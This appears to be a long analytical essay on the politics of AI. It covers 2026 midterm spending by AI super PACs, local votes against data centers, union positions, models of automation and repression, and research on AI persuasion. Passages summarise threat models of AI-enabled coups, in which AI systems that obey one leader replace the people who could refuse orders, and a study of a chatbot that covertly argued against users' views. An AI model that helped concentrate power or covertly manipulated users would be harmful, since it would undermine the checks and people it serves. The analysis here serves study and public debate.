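Some people who fear AI may give up on politics instead of voting against its owners. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* summarizes a study by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, who examined surveys of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in politics, including debates about technology policy.

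Granulo and colleagues gave representative samples in Britain and the United States different accounts of the future, in which AI either replaced workers or created jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. The experiment was meant to rule out the possibility that unhappy people are simply negative about both AI and democracy.

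Reading a short text about the future is a weak substitute for losing a job, and the effect may fade quickly. But the text changed people's attitudes even though they had lost nothing, and Anelli and colleagues found a similar discontent with democracy among workers exposed to robots. Granulo thinks people's beliefs could also change for the better if they heard that democratic choices can shape the effects of AI, though this message would work only as long as people saw such choices being made.

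AI owners would benefit more if people hurt by AI withdrew from politics than if they cast protest votes. In the British study of computers at work, graduates whose industries bought more digital equipment became slightly more likely to vote, but workers without qualifications did not. If AI has a similar effect, the people with the most reason to limit its owners' power will be the least likely to vote.

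## Which groups are organizing for and against the AI industry now?

People who fear AI can vote only for what parties and campaigns offer them. In most parliaments, politicians who talk about AI and jobs mainly want more AI. The industry's clearest defeats in 2026 came in American towns, where residents voted against data centers.

### What politicians say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words about AI and automation in each language, which left 19,411 speeches, and used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model also labeled whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done about it. As a check, a researcher labeled 538 speeches by hand, and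 the model's labels matched in 98% of cases on whether a speech concerned AI and work.

| What speakers wanted | Examples | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI programs | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Limits on surveillance, a say for workers, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, teaching people to use AI | 20.6% |
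| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Politicians almost never proposed paying the people who lose out. Few proposals were counted as compensation partly because the researchers classified a robot tax as regulation, even if the money would go to displaced workers. Chueri and Törnberg also suggest that the people AI has harmed may not yet form a large and stable enough group for parties to court. That fits the payroll evidence, in which the main losers are young people who weren't hired.

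Parties disagreed most about whether AI is a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called it a threat to workers. Between 80% and 86% of speeches from liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right called it an opportunity (a speech could call it both). The radical left mostly wanted restrictions, and the greens split evenly between restriction and adoption. Social democrats described AI as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often but leaned toward adoption.

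Workers exposed to robots are more likely to vote for the radical right, but those who do so because a machine threatens their job are electing politicians who want more such machines. Like the mainstream right, these politicians talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries.

People can also want AI adoption without siding with AI owners. A French deputy who asks for public money to build a rival to OpenAI counts as a supporter of enablement, and growth and national investment made up 39% of what such speakers talked about. Within regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work, at 36%, while software that monitors and manages workers made up only 13%.

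Speeches are a weak guide to what governments will do. Even in early 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred concerned AI and work. Governing parties were more favorable toward AI than opposition parties, so some of these positions may change after an election. For the United States, the study covers the House but not the Senate, where one of the industry's best-known opponents sits.

### Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon

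That opponent is Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers. In September he shared the stage at a Washington conference with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump and a leading voice of the nationalist right. The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), a column by former labor secretary Robert Reich, reports that both men demanded a stop to AI and attacked what Reich calls the "corporate oligarchs" behind it.

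Sanders and Bannon agree more on opposing the AI industry than on what should happen afterwards. Sanders wants workers to get a larger share of the economy's gains, and Bannon wants much less immigration. An alliance like this can block a data center or a law the industry wants, because its members only have to agree to oppose it. It would have a much harder time passing a tax and deciding who gets the money.

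Bannon holds no elected office, which makes it easier for him to break with his party. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argued soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan that a governing party can't campaign convincingly against a boom it is presiding over. Republicans would also lose their technology donors if they turned against AI. Leicht expected Democrats to campaign against AI over lost office jobs and Republicans to reply by pointing to construction work in conservative states.

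Democrats did turn against the industry, but mostly over data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five topics. The parties' averages were close on jobs, safety, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

### Who pays for the campaigns

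*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people trying to influence American AI policy into six groups. Three of them put large sums into the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

Leading the Future is a network that wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network's supporters argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

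Public First wants binding safety rules for the leading AI companies. Like Leading the Future, it has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

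The populist groups are Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI-industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. According to Gage, this faction objects more to who controls AI than to the technology itself, and it wants to make the industry's money so unpopular that candidates refuse it.

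The groups that want stricter rules outspent the group that doesn't, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's figures. Industries normally outspend the people who want to regulate them. The reverse happened here because much of the money for regulation also came from inside the industry, including a donation from Anthropic. Anthropic may hope the rules would burden its rivals more than itself, as railroads did when they backed the regulation of trucks. But a company that believes AI could be catastrophic would also pay for safety rules, so we can't tell Anthropic's motive from the donation alone.

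### One primary in New York

The two industry networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th House district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who helped write New York's AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using campaign filings, puts the total at $21.3 million, more than 40% of what the two networks spent in the primaries.

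Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future got rid of an opponent without gaining an ally. Its spending may still have discouraged other legislators from writing laws like Bores's. That was part of the purpose, since the network wanted to punish lawmakers who pushed for state AI rules, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

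The networks became much more cautious afterwards. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

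### What the midterm results can and can't show

Super PACs advertise their candidates' win rate, but they can raise it by supporting people who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that served as a model for the AI groups. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

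Leading the Future also did well in safe seats, but it lost all three competitive races it entered on the Republican side. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Those defeats don't look like a verdict on AI money when compared with Public First's results. The table covers the general-election contests Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

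| Network | What it wants | Its Democrats | Its Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, no state AI laws | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Together, the Democrats won all five of their races and the Republicans won one of eight. In Florida's 25th district the two networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and he beat the Republican whom Public First supported. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result much better than the candidate's side in the argument over AI. (The sample is small, and it includes a San Francisco seat that no Republican was likely to win.)

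Democrats did well almost everywhere in the 2026 U.S. midterms. They won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. They also took a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

The same wave makes the populists' record harder to judge. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans in a terrible year for their party. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A Democratic wave doesn't explain his loss, but one race isn't enough to show that the populists' money caused it.

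Newsweek's scorecard has a similar problem. It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication as AI boosters. This would suggest that supporting AI hurt their chances only if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats.

The wave could also hide an effect of AI on the election, because ads against data centers and technology companies may have helped to create it. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, nearly twice the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in total. *A generative election* (Merchant 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but people often name whatever the campaigns have been talking about.

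### Why towns voted against data centers

Local votes are easier to interpret because the ballot question was about data centers and didn't involve a candidate's party. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and the side that limited or opposed data centers won 40 of them. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that this side had won 46 of the year's 47 measures by mid-November, with four more votes due in December.

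The measures differed in strength. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. Two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition. Others changed zoning rules or required a public vote on projects above a certain size. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and several passed with more than 70% of the vote.

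Harwood, North Dakota, is the one exception, but its vote hardly shows enthusiasm for data centers. Residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews for all large developments. The measure wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data center the town had already cleared the way for, and the mayor argued that the reviews would cost a small city too much.

The measures were mostly about buildings and the electricity they use. Several Ohio towns banned only data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. A measure in Wisconsin requires a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million, whatever it is for. Under these measures, residents can still use ChatGPT, and a local bank can still replace its tellers with software that runs in another state.

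Reporters who covered the votes describe similar motives. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise from cooling systems. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control. These accounts come from reporters and campaigners, not from a survey of voters.

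Many people also resented that the public was helping pay for data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organizer in Texas, where a tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost the state up to $3.3 billion. He said rural voters noticed that the politicians closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers." Husted seems to have seen the danger, because he sponsored a bill to stop power companies from charging households for grid upgrades that data centers needed. The bill didn't pass, and he lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers."

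Power prices, water, land and tax breaks therefore probably explain most of the local votes. Fear of AI may also have contributed, and it could matter more elsewhere. A company that pays for its own power lines and gives up its tax break might win over neighbors who worry about their bills, but that wouldn't reassure neighbors who expect AI to take their jobs.

The score of 40 out of 41 also exaggerates how hostile the country is, because a town is more likely to hold a vote if its residents are already angry. In Clarksville, Arkansas, opponents collected 425 signatures for each of the two measures on the December ballot. Residents who like the tax revenue, as many homeowners in Loudoun County do, have less reason to organize a referendum. But hostility extends beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In a May Gallup survey,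 seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

A single town has little leverage over a company that can build in the next county, but states have much more. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on new data centers. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996.

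### Unions on both sides

Unions of electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers have mostly supported data centers, because a large project can mean years of work. An electrician earns the same for wiring a data center whether or not the computers inside later replace bank tellers. These unions can therefore be reliable allies of AI owners on permits, but they have no reason to support them on layoffs, copyright or taxes. Their support could disappear if the companies hired nonunion crews or the construction boom ended.

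The construction jobs didn't protect Republican candidates as Leicht thought they might. An electrician from two counties away may gain from a data center, but most people who live near it don't, and they outnumber the workers who do.

Teachers' unions have taken a more complicated position. The American Federation of Teachers helps fund Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the AI industry's political spending. Yet in 2025 the same union announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in using AI, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two decisions are compatible, because a teacher can want help with marking and still object when the company selling it tries to influence who represents her in Congress. Teachers are also less likely than translators or call-center staff to lose their jobs to AI, which makes it easier for them to hold both positions.

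Hollywood writers and actors both went on strike against the studios in 2023 and bargained over AI. The writers' contract prevents studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The actors' contract requires consent and payment before a studio uses a digital copy of a performer. Unlike the dockers of 1960, who sold their work rules for money, the Hollywood unions went on strike to get new rules. They could do so because the studios still needed nearly everyone who walked out. Rules like these become harder to defend once studios can make films without union members that people want to watch.

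Office staff are the most exposed to AI and the least organized. The Communications Workers of America, which represents many call-center workers, backed a 2025 Senate bill that would make companies tell callers when they are talking to AI and let them ask for a person. But fewer than one in ten private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and young people who can't get a first office job have no workplace where they could join one.

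These differences make it hard for American unions to act together on AI. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, includes both electricians and teachers. If it called for a halt to data centers, it would be asking some of its members to give up work to protect the jobs of others.

### Divided staff at the AI companies

People who work in AI have donated to every side of this fight. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future. Some people at OpenAI, Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street gave to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First. Other AI-industry employees and the teachers' unions gave to Guardrails Alliance. An employee's political position therefore can't be inferred from the employer's.

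Many of these donors are acting against their financial interest, at least in the short run, because their shares would probably be worth more if nobody regulated their company. Anthropic's staff are a partial exception because they can support safety rules without opposing their employer, whereas an OpenAI employee who makes the same donation is opposing the company's president.

Some employees went further and left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down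 when it needs to.

Two resignations are weak evidence of what thousands of other employees think, and an AI company can usually replace a researcher who leaves. Former employees' influence comes mainly from what they know. Someone who used to write a company's safety reports can explain how it tests its models, which a voter in Ohio can't see for herself the way she can see a data center or her electricity bill.

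## When could rulers and owners do without public consent?

The towns that voted against data centers in 2026 won because officials, courts and police usually carry out what voters decide, even when a rich company wants something else. Rulers have practical reasons to accept this, since they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run the administration, and angry people can refuse. If machines did most of those things, rulers and AI owners could safely ignore much more anger.

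### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

Before railways, a state could move and feed only a limited number of soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century. Precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century.

Governments that conscripted men found it harder to deny them the vote. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote" around the time Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901. In Britain, men had to live in one place for a year to vote, so soldiers could lose the vote by going to war. Parliament's 1918 reform gave the vote to almost all men over 21, to younger men who had served, and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of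 that age for Vietnam.

Military service didn't always bring rights, though. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia conscripted men while its voting system gave the rich most of the say in its parliament. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship when it fought the Second World War with a huge conscript army. Rights could also come without war, as when women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the threat of revolution led rulers to extend the vote. A ruler facing unrest can promise higher benefits, but he can withdraw them once the unrest ends. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise much harder to break. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly attributes the welfare state to governments' fear of socialist revolution.

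New technology can also take power away from a group. Carvalho gives the example of the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, whose skill with a sword was of little use against conscripted peasants with modern rifles. He worries that AI could similarly take power from ordinary people by ending the elite's dependence on them, an outcome he presents as unlikely but very bad.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

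Oil states already live on income that takes few workers to produce, which is why the argument for token taxes compares them with states that would live on AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the same comparison and argues that a state or company that earns its money from AI gains little from educating people, and so has less reason to do it.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. Oil wealth also didn't move many people into the industrial and service jobs where workers elsewhere had learned to organize.

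Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many oil dictatorships had been dictatorships before they found oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. In reply, Jørgen Andersen and Ross found that oil did help dictators after governments seized control of it in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit.

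Both sides' findings fit the view that oil helps existing dictators stay in power more than it destroys established democracies. Norway, already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, is the usual example. This is moderately good news for countries that are democracies when AI income arrives. The argument about the 1970s also suggests that it matters who receives that income. A government that takes most of it could come to resemble an oil state, while one that takes little might face companies richer than itself.

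But oil revenue replaces only taxes. An oil state still needs clerks, teachers, police officers and soldiers, while AI might also do some of their work.

### Taxes or force

*Automation and Repression*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, models how owners might respond if automation made a revolt more likely. In the model, owners live on income from capital and workers live on wages. Workers don't know exactly how strong the regime is, and a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join. Those who stay home keep their wages, while those who join a successful revolt get a reward that grows with the owners' income.

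The regime's chance of surviving equals labor's share of income divided by capital's share, divided again by a number that measures the threat of revolt. In one case Acemoglu and colleagues set this number at 3.25, which means that the reward for a successful rebel is 3.25 times the capital income per worker. If labor and capital each get half of all income, the regime survives with a probability of 1/3.25, or 31%. If automation cuts labor's share to 30%, the chance falls to 13%. (These numbers illustrate the model and don't describe any real country.)

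A single firm ignores this danger because its own machines barely affect it. Owners as a group would like to control the danger, so the model includes a state that acts in their interest and has three tools.

It can limit automation. If it has no other tool, it chooses the level that maximizes workers' total pay. More automation would raise the owners' income, but it would also raise the reward for revolt by the same proportion. These two effects cancel, leaving only workers' total pay to maximize.

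The state can redistribute by taxing everyone and spending the money on public services that rebels would lose. This lets owners automate more. But as labor's share of income shrinks, workers have less to lose from a revolt, so the state has to raise taxes and spend more on these services to prevent one.

It can also repress, which costs a fixed share of output however automated the economy is. In the illustrated case, repression costs 65% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt, and each dollar of public services is worth four dollars to workers. The table compares the two policies at the same labor share, using the model's formulas.

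| Labor's share of income | Tax rate under redistribution | Chance the regime survives under redistribution | Owners' expected share of output, redistribution | Owners' expected share of output, repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 88% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 49% | 68% | 32% | 24% |
| Almost zero | 50% | 62% | 31% | 33% |

In the last row, owners who redistribute keep half of output with a 62% chance of survival, for an average of 31% of output. Owners who repress keep 35% with a 95% chance of survival, for an average of 33%. At a labor share of 30%, repression is not worthwhile because it costs nearly everything the owners earn.

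The state does better to repress than to redistribute when the threat of revolt exceeds a switch point, which falls as the economy accumulates capital. Here the threat is 3.25 and the switch point falls toward about 3.01, so the state redistributes at first and represses later. With a threat of 3 it would redistribute forever, and with a much stronger threat it would repress from the start.

The switch comes somewhat earlier than the table suggests, because a repressive state can automate more without worrying about workers. By the model's formulas, it happens when labor's share of income falls to about 9%, and the share then drops below 1%. American workers still receive more than half of national income, so this example describes a very different economy from today's.

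However, 65% of output is a very high cost for repression. If repression cost less than about 47% of output, owners would eventually choose it at every level of threat the model covers, because redistribution ends up taking half of output and still leaves some risk of revolt. The model excludes threats so weak that redistribution can remove them completely. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make repression cheaper. Creating new tasks for workers doesn't change the point at which owners switch to repression.

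Governments have used both repression and compensation in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Mexico, where the state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, and the United States, where officials found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Brazil mixed the two policies when landless people protested in the 1990s. These cases don't test the prediction that countries switch to repression as they automate, and Acemoglu and colleagues say systematic evidence is still needed.

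### When owners would gain from a coup

In an extension of the model, the country starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority, and they vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Owners can accept this tax, or overthrow the government and pay for repression.

In the long run, owners gain from a coup if the tax rate is higher than the share they would expect to lose under repression. If repression costs 65% of output and leaves a 5% risk of revolt, owners expect to keep about 33%, so they would tolerate taxes of up to 67%. If it costs 20% with the same risk of revolt, they expect to keep 76%, so a coup is worthwhile at any tax above 24%. Owners tolerate higher taxes early on, before the country has much capital.

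The extension implies that a democracy becomes less safe as it gets better at taxing owners, but it assumes that owners can carry out a coup whenever they want and care only about money. Many would hesitate to end elections even if it made them richer, and those who tried might end up in prison.

### Divided owners and workers with savings

The model also treats owners as a single group, but they already disagree about chip exports and regulation. A coup would give them reason to fear the ruler, who would no longer answer to courts and could take an owner's company as easily as a worker's benefits. In June 2026, a government quickly restricted access to Anthropic's best models, but Anthropic could still turn to lawyers and courts. Owners who don't expect to be close to the ruler therefore have a selfish reason to defend democracy.

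Unity among owners would matter even for limiting automation. Each firm gains by automating while the others hold back, so owners would need a government to restrain every firm. But governments that compete with other countries over AI may refuse.

Workers aren't one group either. Nurses whose pay is rising have little reason to join a revolt with translators whose work has disappeared. This probably makes the threat of revolt weaker than in a model with identical workers, which gives owners less reason to repress workers but also less reason to pay them.

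Workers in the model own no shares. Suppose they owned some, and would lose their dividends as well as their wages if they rebelled. We can extend the survival formula by adding those dividends to what workers would lose and subtracting them from what they could seize. With labor's share at 30% and the threat at 3.25, the regime's chance of surviving without redistribution or repression would change as follows.

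| Share of capital that workers own | Chance the regime survives |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| 12% | 19% |
| 40% | 42% |

The middle row is close to the distribution of American stock outside retirement accounts, 88% of which belongs to the richest tenth of families. Today's ownership would therefore ease tensions only a little, but much broader ownership could ease them considerably. Broader ownership would also give more voters a reason to oppose high taxes on capital, which would weaken the case for a coup.

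But shares can provide income without control, as Anthropic's ordinary stock does. Small shareholders rely on courts to stop the people in charge from keeping the dividends or issuing themselves more stock. After a coup, small shareholders could lose that protection along with the vote.

### Soldiers, police and officials

The model treats repression as something owners can buy, although Acemoglu and colleagues note that it requires forces willing to act against citizens. Members of those forces earn wages and have relatives who might lose their jobs. They also have to consider their pensions and whether a future court might convict them.

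In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In 2011 the Tunisian army declined to put down the protests, and the president fled. The same year Bahrain crushed its protests with Saudi troops and its own security forces. Some of its forces were recruited abroad, and foreign recruits have fewer relatives among the protesters.

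Officials can defeat a coup too. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin, and the German army's commanders refused to fight them. The elected government fled and called for a general strike. Many civil servants refused to take orders from the new rulers, and the central bank wouldn't give them money. The new rulers gave up within a week.

AI could change these people's leverage in the same way it changes other workers'. A program that finds a suspect's face in a crowd complements police officers, while a drone that patrols by itself replaces them. A ruler who needs fewer officers can afford to pay each one more. An annual bonus of $50,000 per officer costs $15 billion for 300,000 officers but $500 million for 10,000. A ruler could therefore afford to buy the loyalty of the remaining officers well before machines replace them all.

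A small force is also dangerous for the ruler who depends on it. Its members can organize more easily than 300,000 people, and if nobody can replace them, they hold a chokepoint, as Samsung's chip workers did. They could demand a share of the AI income or take over the government themselves.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI research organization Forethought, considers what happens if AI removes all need for the soldiers, civil servants and workers on whom even dictators now depend. Any of these people might refuse an order, but AI systems that obeyed one leader would not, and strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' work.

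Ruling without public consent would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers, and armies and governments would have to give it real authority. Forethought expects pressure to make military and government AI obey both the law and its leaders, and thinks the risk is much lower when several companies have similar systems. But a ruler may need to replace only the people most likely to refuse orders.

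### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies and governments serving them. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and institutions also need them, so institutions that neglect them too badly stop working. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Even the cruelest governments in history needed people, and that limited what they could do. The slow handover of decisions to AI that the paper describes could remove this limit.

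A good reply is that governments already look after many people whose work they don't need. In rich countries, retired people produce little for the market but receive some of the largest public benefits, because they vote and other voters expect to grow old. Laws and elections can also outlast the conditions that produced them, as when European countries abolished conscription but kept universal suffrage.

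These examples don't fully answer the argument, though. Workers pay for most pensions, and the countries that gave up conscription still needed taxpayers. No modern state has yet run with hardly any workers, so we can't know from history whether voting rights would survive in one. They would probably last longest in countries where courts, parties and the army were used to obeying election results before the change began.

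### Could AI make consent cheaper?

Rulers who still need votes might find it easier to change people's minds than to share income with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade others in written conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

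AI was more persuasive than every group. It moved people's agreement with a political position about 5 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and about 6 points further than the canvassers did. In another test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were poor at noticing false ones.

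Among the people whom the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A ruler who wanted lasting support would therefore have to keep persuading people, and in these experiments the researchers paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

Persuasion hidden in everyday chats works much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but voters can refuse to have one.

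A one-point shift can still decide a close election, and the experiment doesn't show what years of hidden persuasion on many subjects would do. But it is better evidence about everyday use than studies in which people agree to take part in an argument, and it suggests that owning a popular chatbot doesn't give a company easy control over what its users think.

AI might matter more as a replacement for political advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots persuaded better than standard campaign ads. Rich campaigns could gain most, although cheap AI could also help a small charity that can't afford canvassers.

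AI owners have a further advantage because they decide what their models will argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.6 refused in five of ten test runs to argue for a flat tax that would cost poorer people more. The company could likewise make its models refuse to argue for a tax on AI. The study also found that telling people they were talking to an AI did little to protect them from being persuaded, while showing them the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions made it less persuasive.

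Rulers who can easily change public opinion might prefer a divided public to one that agrees with them. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) models an elite that needs a majority but doesn't know which policy it will want next year. To reverse a policy that 80% of people support, the elite has to move 30 points of opinion, but if 52% support it, the elite has to move only 2. The elite therefore prefers a public divided almost evenly, which it can tip either way. If there is a rival elite, it can tip an even split just as easily, so each side has some reason to build a larger majority that the other can't quickly undo.

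Few signs of such persuasive power had appeared in real politics by late 2026. American campaigns were trying out AI text messages before the midterms, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments haven't carried over to the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects them to be hard to reproduce there. AI companies make the most persuasive systems available, and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms, yet voters in 40 of 41 local contests chose to limit or oppose data centers.

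## Which groups are likely to support or resist concentrated AI power?

Owners and rulers can't yet run a country without other people or change those people's minds at will, so anyone who wants unchecked power over AI needs supporters. Many groups will want more AI, and some will side with its owners on taxes or building permits, but few have good reason to give up the courts and elections that protect their share of the gains.

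### A rule for sorting the groups

A group is more likely to support AI owners the more it gains from AI through pay, property or state protection, the harder its members are to replace, and the less they fear losing their position.

People who gain from AI have a reason to want its owners to prosper. Those who are hard to replace can keep their gains, while competing suppliers undercut each other until they have nothing extra, as in Mohseni's chokepoint result. Support for concentrated power depends most on whether people fear losing out later. An electrician who earns more this year but expects robots to take over the work in ten years needs a contract, a court or an election to hold the owners to their promises. Only people who expect to stay close to whoever is in charge can do without such protection, and few can hold such positions.

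The rule describes interests, but people often vote by party or blame someone else for their losses. Workers who are hard to replace can also disagree with their employer more safely. The forecasts below run to the end of 2028 and mostly describe the United States. Where evidence from 2026 contradicts the rule, they follow the evidence. High confidence means roughly a four-in-five chance of being right, medium about two in three, and low slightly better than a guess.

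| Group | AI adoption | Concentrated AI power | Confidence | What would prove this wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI staff with equity | For | Split: loyal over profits, but many want outside checks | Medium | Most staff donations go to candidates who oppose safety rules |
| Large shareholders | For | Tolerate founders' control, but not a ruler who could seize their shares | Medium | Big funds refuse to buy AI shares that carry no real vote |
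| Senior professionals | For | Opposed in principle, rarely active | Medium | AI decides many of their votes while their pay is still rising |
| Junior office and software workers | Use it, but want limits on replacing staff | Opposed, poorly organized | Medium | They become friendlier to AI companies than older workers while entry-level hiring stays weak |
| Creative workers | Split over tools, against unpaid copying | Opposed | High | Their unions drop their demands for consent and payment |
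| Building trades | For, especially data centers | Indifferent while the work lasts | High | The electricians' union backs a national halt to construction during the boom |
| Care workers | For paperwork tools, against monitoring | Mildly opposed | Low | Care unions campaign alongside AI owners |
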